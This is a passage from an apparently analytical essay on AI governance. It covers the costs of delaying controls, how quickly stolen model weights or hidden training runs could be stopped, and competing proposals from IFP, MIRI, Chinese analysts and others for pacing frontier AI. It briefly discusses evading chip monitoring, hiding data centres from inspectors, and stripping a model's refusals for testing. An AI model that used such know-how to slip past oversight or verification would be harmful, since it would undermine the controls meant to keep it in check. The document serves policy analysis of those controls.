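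Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this exercise. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They also doubt that anyone can quantify lost freedom. These are good reasons not to base a policy on any one row of the table. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help under almost any assumption, such as better defences and early warning systems.

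Preparation does well in the model for a similar reason. Suppose a government spends 2 during the wait on protecting weights and developing ways to check compliance. If this cuts the chance of spread to 40% and raises the chance that controls work to 90%, the total cost of waiting is 19.4. That is lower than the cost of any other choice when spread is fast, including imposing good controls now.

The two improvements are worth much more together, because good controls help little once the capability has spread and slower spread helps little if the controls then fail. With the same spending of 2, slower spread alone would reduce the cost of waiting only from 27.3 to 26.6, and better controls alone would reduce it to 25.7. If preparation achieved nothing, waiting would cost 29.3. Preparation would still be worth trying if it had more than about a 20% chance of achieving both improvements.

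Adaptation in Toner's sense reduces the harm even after the capability has spread. If spending 2 on defences reduced the harm from 100 to 60, the loss from waiting would be 19.1, even if the capability spread fast and controls were weak. That is about as good as the successful preparation in the table, and it does not depend on keeping anything secret.

Better evidence could replace some of these assumptions:

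- **The chance of danger:** trials that measure how much a model helps novices with a harmful task.
- **The chance of spread:** the lag between closed and open models for that particular ability, compared with the planned length of the wait. If the lag is four to seven months and a closed model already has the ability, a wait of one year probably implies a figure well above 70%.
- **The chance that controls work:** exercises in which a skilled team tries to evade them. Counting seized chips is not enough, because it doesn't show how many got through.
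- **The value of preparation:** how quickly defenders repair serious flaws and how many users install the repairs, which VulnCheck's figures measure only in part.

The size of the harm is the hardest value to establish, since nobody wants to learn it from experience.

### Timely warning for a stolen copy and for a new training run

Whether governments can meet the timely-warning condition for AI depends on whether the violator copies an existing model or trains a new one.

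A thief could copy a model with a trillion weights over an ordinary office connection in a little over two hours. If the owner takes a day to notice and another to respond, the thief will have had the full copy for almost two days. Even immediate detection would help only if the owner cut the connection within those two hours. After that, no response can recover the copy, although the thief may still need time to prepare an attack. If a developer publishes the weights, there is no time to respond at all.

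Better security can change this result. The slow outgoing connection described earlier would stretch the copying to almost 12 days, so an owner who needed two days to notice and respond could still stop it. But the owner has to install the connection beforehand, and it would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. Decisions about security and release therefore have to be made in advance, because a warning comes too late.

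A large new training run leaves more time. The example used earlier took 90 days on 32,000 chips. If inspectors discovered it after 30 days and governments needed 45 days to stop it, they would stop it 15 days before it finished. If the response took three months, as in the earlier nuclear example, they would be 30 days too late. They could gain time by noticing the project earlier, while its owner was still buying chips and building the data centre. A registry of chips would help even if it didn't show how people used them.

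Hendrycks and colleagues claim that satellites can easily reveal undeclared data centres. That is too confident for a site of this size, which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate a determined government might be able to hide. To speed up the response, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments could sabotage a rival's dangerous project, for example through cyberattacks on its data centres. Sabotage might be quick, but it could start a wider conflict, and it would give every country a reason to hide its data centres from inspectors, as Iran now hides its nuclear sites.

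Even a good margin would not last long. If algorithms improved sixfold in a year, the same 32,000 chips could finish an equivalent run in 15 days, too soon for a response that takes 75 days. Or about 5,300 chips could do it in 90 days, and outsiders would struggle to spot a site that small even if nobody was hiding it. A government that delays limits on training should therefore recalculate these times at least once a year, and sooner if algorithms improve faster than expected.

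Monitoring a training run also gives officials time to prepare for the resulting model. They have until the run ends to decide how the developer must protect the weights and who may have them.

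## In what order have people proposed to take AI measures?

People who want governments to prepare for more powerful AI disagree about where to begin. Some would first gather information and hire experts, or agree on definitions with China. Others would start by controlling chips. A few would stop the most dangerous development at once and allow it again only when they know how to make it safe. The first step matters because it determines what developers may do while everyone else is still deciding.

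### Preparing before setting limits

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

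The signatories were worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They explained that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get a benefit of 3 if both slow down and 2 if neither does. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Whatever its rival does, each company is better off not slowing down, so both end up with 2, although both would prefer 3. A government could get each of them 3 by making both slow down and checking that they did, which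 helps to explain why the employees wrote to Washington.

The letter does not specify how anyone would know when to slow development, who would decide, or how much slower it should be. That vagueness probably made it easier for more than a thousand people at rival companies to sign, but it leaves the second step undefined.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to supply the missing steps. It finds good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but mixed evidence on whether this is speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models improved faster than the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

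IFP therefore proposes pacing AI development only under certain conditions. Officials would work out in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to serving customers, making AI research safer or strengthening society's defences. Development could still be much faster than it is today.

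Most of IFP's 23 recommendations would be useful even if the danger never arrived. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, would get at least $84 million a year and would draft the thresholds. IFP also wants far more work on verification, a field with barely 50 people worldwide. One of its ideas is a contest to test monitoring equipment against people trying to beat it. Each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. A team could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one.

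The plan is weakest when a company crosses the threshold. In IFP's version, crossing it would only lead officials to consider moving resources, so they would still have the hardest argument, about whether to move them, under pressure.

IFP also recommends tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and action against distillation. It estimates that such policies could extend the American lead over Chinese models from about eight months to more than two years in the best case. A longer lead would let American companies slow down without falling behind, but someone would have to decide to use it that way. The country that was ahead in multiple-warhead missiles was reluctant to give up its advantage, and a two-year lead in AI could make the United States similarly reluctant.

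Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) would postpone more. It proposes that governments avoid most binding rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to regulate later. Companies would report to the government on their models, employees could report dangers without losing their jobs, and public agencies would test models and hire many more specialists. The burden on companies would be small. For instance, an abandoned American proposal would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

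Winter and Bullock would spend an "almost unlimited amount of money" on this. They argue that if AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is still worth paying for. The same argument could justify restrictions that had only a small chance of preventing a disaster. They answer that restrictions can do harm, for example by delaying technology that would have prevented a pandemic, whereas a useless testing programme mostly wastes money. This is a fair distinction, although even governments have limited supplies of experts and attention.

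A bigger problem is that they don't say what would trigger regulation. Governments would act "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", and people who profit from AI will tend to find the evidence unclear for longer than others will. Winter and Bullock are more careful about what happens if governments don't act. They opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because Congress passes so few laws that the ban would probably have left the country with no AI rules. The US Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 in 2025.

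### Agreeing on definitions

Liu Chong has proposed starting with a shared vocabulary. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to China's Ministry of State Security. The South China Morning Post reported his proposal a few days after the September 2026 summit, according to the South Korean news outlet Newspim.

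Liu wants the United States and China to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when rising risk should lead developers to slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share model weights or change its industrial policy. He doubts that fixed red lines would work, because the technology changes too fast. He prefers responses that both sides adjust as the risk changes. The arrangement should survive even if competition over chips gets worse.

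A colleague at CICIR, Li Yan, suggested a slightly different start in an essay for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, with the two countries notifying each other of major incidents and rehearsing extreme scenarios together. Li is also more open to red lines, as a way to limit how intense the competition becomes.

Definitions matter because misunderstandings are easy. In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) explains in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, and that the article may express the journal's view rather than a new policy. An American official who read only a translation might see a change that Beijing did not intend. English terms need clearer definitions too. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*,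 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that receives a warning needs to know at once which it is dealing with.

Some American proposals begin with similar steps. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that experts exchange technical practices without negotiating a deal, and would leave export controls and open-source model policy out of the talks. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also calls for a way to define urgent safety concerns, but proposes that the two governments explore pacing at the same time.

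Leaving out the most disputed subjects makes it easier to start talks, but it also removes the release of model weights from the agenda, which is the decision that would be most harmful to postpone. Talks about vocabulary could easily produce only a glossary. Liu's third definition is the most promising way to avoid this, because two governments that agreed on when training should stop would already have agreed on a trigger.

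### Controlling chips first

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "compute pause button" that combines limits inside chips, tracking of chips and their buyers, and legal tools such as licences and production caps. Governments would build the system before they needed it, though a production cap would restrict developers from the first day.

Starting early makes sense because chips without the necessary features stay in use for years. But the design would also determine what happens when officials fail to act, which is not a purely technical question. If a chip needs a new licence every few months, a dispute inside the licensing body could shut down a hospital's software along with a dangerous training run. The same dispute would let the dangerous run continue if the chip works until somebody orders it to stop.

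Ordinary export controls are easier to introduce, but they have gaps. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in access to it. It attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, chips that foreign factories may be making for Chinese front companies, and rentals abroad. The White House has claimed, for example, that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's most advanced chips in Thailand. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips addresses the rental gap, so one version of a chips-first policy is already under way. However, it has no agreed second step and no criteria for when to tighten or lift the controls.

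### A halt first, permission later

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, would make restriction the default. In 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. Anyone with more computing power than about 16 H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

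The argument for this order is that governments cannot learn from a mistake that nobody survives. If AI carries that risk, waiting for more information loses its usual benefit, and governments have to stop before they are sure the danger is real.

It is much less clear how the halt would end. The members would have to be confident that development could continue safely, and nobody can currently show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If they demanded that proof, a temporary ban could become permanent, and the world would lose whatever medicines and other benefits later models would have brought. MIRI's researchers think the danger justifies that risk. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

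*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), another MIRI paper, is easier to combine with the other proposals. It lists what governments would need in order to stop dangerous work, including ways to track chips, monitor their use and keep model weights from spreading. Governments could build all of this before deciding whether to halt. IFP also recommends much of this list, so people who disagree about whether to stop could still agree on a good deal of the early work. Similarly, Winter and Bullock think an international ban would be bad policy, but they ask its supporters to back the preparations they propose in the meantime.

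### Triggers, decision-makers and defaults

| Proposal | First step | What waits | Trigger for the next step | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Develop the tools for a slowdown | Whether to slow down | None given | Not specified | Companies carry on |
| IFP | Information, testing and verification research | Moving resources away from dangerous research | Thresholds drafted by CAISI | Government, with the companies | Companies carry on |
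| Winter and Bullock | Reporting, testing and hiring | Most binding rules | Clear evidence of a need | Elected governments and their agencies | Existing law applies |
| Liu Chong | Shared definitions | Detailed joint rules | Greater understanding and trust | The United States and China | Each follows its own rules |
| Compute pause button | Chip tracking, licences and built-in limits | When to stop particular training runs | Training that regulators judge too dangerous | An international system of regulators | Depends on whether chips need renewed licences |
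| MIRI's draft treaty | Ban large training runs and some research | Permission to resume | Confidence that development can be safe | Member governments | The ban stays |

The first four proposals can start without new verification technology, but IFP's second step needs it, at least between rival countries. With today's tools, a government that doubted another's promise would have to insist on large-scale inspections or on switching data centres off. IFP warns that "pacing" might then become a euphemism for pausing. Liu's shared rule on when to stop training would face the same problem once one side suspected the other of ignoring it.

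The pause button depends from the start on limits inside chips, which nobody has yet shown to be secure against a hostile government.

MIRI's drafters believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. That seems too optimistic, since inspectors could close the large data centres they know about but could not find every cluster of 17 chips.

### If-then commitments

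Several of these proposals rely on an *if-then commitment*, in which a measured capability triggers a duty the parties agreed on beforehand. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, its developer must not release it without specified safeguards. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea at length in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

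Such a commitment can help people who disagree about the future of AI to compromise. Someone who expects progress to level off can accept a strict duty because they don't expect anything to trigger it, while those who expect rapid progress get the duty in place before it is needed. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds will produce such compromises. This works less well if people who expect progress to level off fear that the test will give false alarms, so both sides need to trust it.

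They also need to choose the right thing to measure. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later, DeepSeek released R1, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair because that figure leaves out earlier experiments and staff, but the model would still have fallen well below the bill's threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the threshold, which is faster than passing a new law but gives more power to unelected officials. A threshold based on what the model can do would go out of date more slowly than one based on cost.

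### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made one of the best-known if-then commitments in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable, and to pause development if the safeguards fell behind.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution. The test results were ambiguous, and the company could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

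A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead committed to publishing safety plans and risk reports. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

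This is a serious argument, because in the numerical example above a company that slows down alone gets 1 while its rival gets 4, and the rival's model still reaches the public. But critics object that Anthropic was bound by the trigger and was also able to remove it. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, tested its own models and could rewrite the policy when the promise began to look too burdensome. It had carried out the duty to add filters and security, which it could manage, but it gave up the duty to pause, which might have made it lose its place among the leading developers. Outsiders who had relied on the pledge to pause had no say in the change.

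A stronger commitment would bind competitors too and require someone other than the developer to do the measuring. It could also require a year's notice of any change, so that a company could not cancel a duty in the month it fell due. A company cannot repeal a law by itself, although governments also drop rules. The emails to the government that Winter and Bullock mention never became compulsory, because officials abandoned the plan after President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI.

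Amodei seems to want limits that apply to everyone. Five months after Anthropic dropped its own pledge, he signed a letter asking the government to help build the means for a collective slowdown.

### A staged rule for open-weight models

A staged rule suits the release of open-weight models with strong cyber abilities, because nobody can reverse a release and testers can partly measure the danger. A general ban has little support even among worried developers. In July 2026 Anthropic declined to sign an open letter defending open-weight models, but it also said it had "never advocated for a ban" on them, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

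A narrower rule might look like this. The numbers are only illustrative.

- **Interim measure:** A developer that plans to publish the weights of a large general-purpose model gives a copy to a national testing institute 30 days beforehand. During that time it may offer the model through its own servers but may not publish the weights.
- **Evidence:** The institute removes the model's refusals, as a user could after downloading it, and measures how often the model breaks into simulated company networks without human help. It also finds out whether any published model can do as well, and how quickly defenders are repairing the flaws that such models find.
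- **Trigger:** The model succeeds in at least 30 of 100 attempts, and no published model does. The developer must then keep the weights private for six months and give selected defenders access.
- **Expiry date:** The hold ends after six months, or earlier if someone else publishes an equally capable model. The whole rule lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it.
- **Default:** If the institute misses its deadline, the weights stay private for another 30 days and then the developer may publish them. If the legislature does not renew the rule, developers decide for themselves again.

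The institute would do the measuring and the legislature would set the threshold, so a developer could not remove the trigger as Anthropic did. The hold would also end once an equally capable model is public, because it would no longer be useful. Officials would then not have to keep pursuing the growing number of developers who can build such a model.

The number of attempts affects how often the test gives the wrong result. If the institute ran only ten attempts and set the threshold at three successes, a model with a true success rate of 20% would trigger the hold by luck about a third of the time, and a model with a true rate of 40% would fail to trigger it about one time in six. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30, each of these errors would happen less than 2% of the time.

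Even a precise test can miss an ability. A model that succeeded in 25 attempts in the laboratory might succeed in more than 30 one month after its release, once users had found better ways to prompt or retrain it. The institute could lower the threshold to leave a margin, but it would then hold back a larger number of harmless models.

The default for a missed deadline is also a compromise. It prevents officials from blocking a model by never finishing their work, but an institute without enough staff could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. The rule would achieve little unless the legislature also paid for the testing.

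Developers outside the rule are probably its greatest weakness. Suppose a developer covered by the rule is ready to publish five months after the first closed model gains the ability, and a foreign developer is ready after seven. The hold then delays the spread by two months, not six. In general:

*delay gained = the shorter of the hold and the lead over the next publisher outside the rule*

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule that applied only in the United States would often achieve nothing. The delay would also do little good if defenders worked as slowly during it as the volunteers did after the restricted release of Mythos Preview. A hold on publication does not stop theft either, and IFP believes well-resourced governments can already steal weights from the leading companies.

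The United States and China could close the largest gap by adopting the same rule. They could check the basic promise with existing methods, but they would have to agree on a common test, for which the shared definitions that Liu wants would be useful. Each would also have to trust the other's institute to run the test honestly. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows for now.

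There is also little time to pass this rule. IFP estimates that Chinese organisations will be able to widely deploy a model with the abilities of Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. If so, a legislature that passed the rule in 2027 would have to set its trigger at an ability that no published model yet has.
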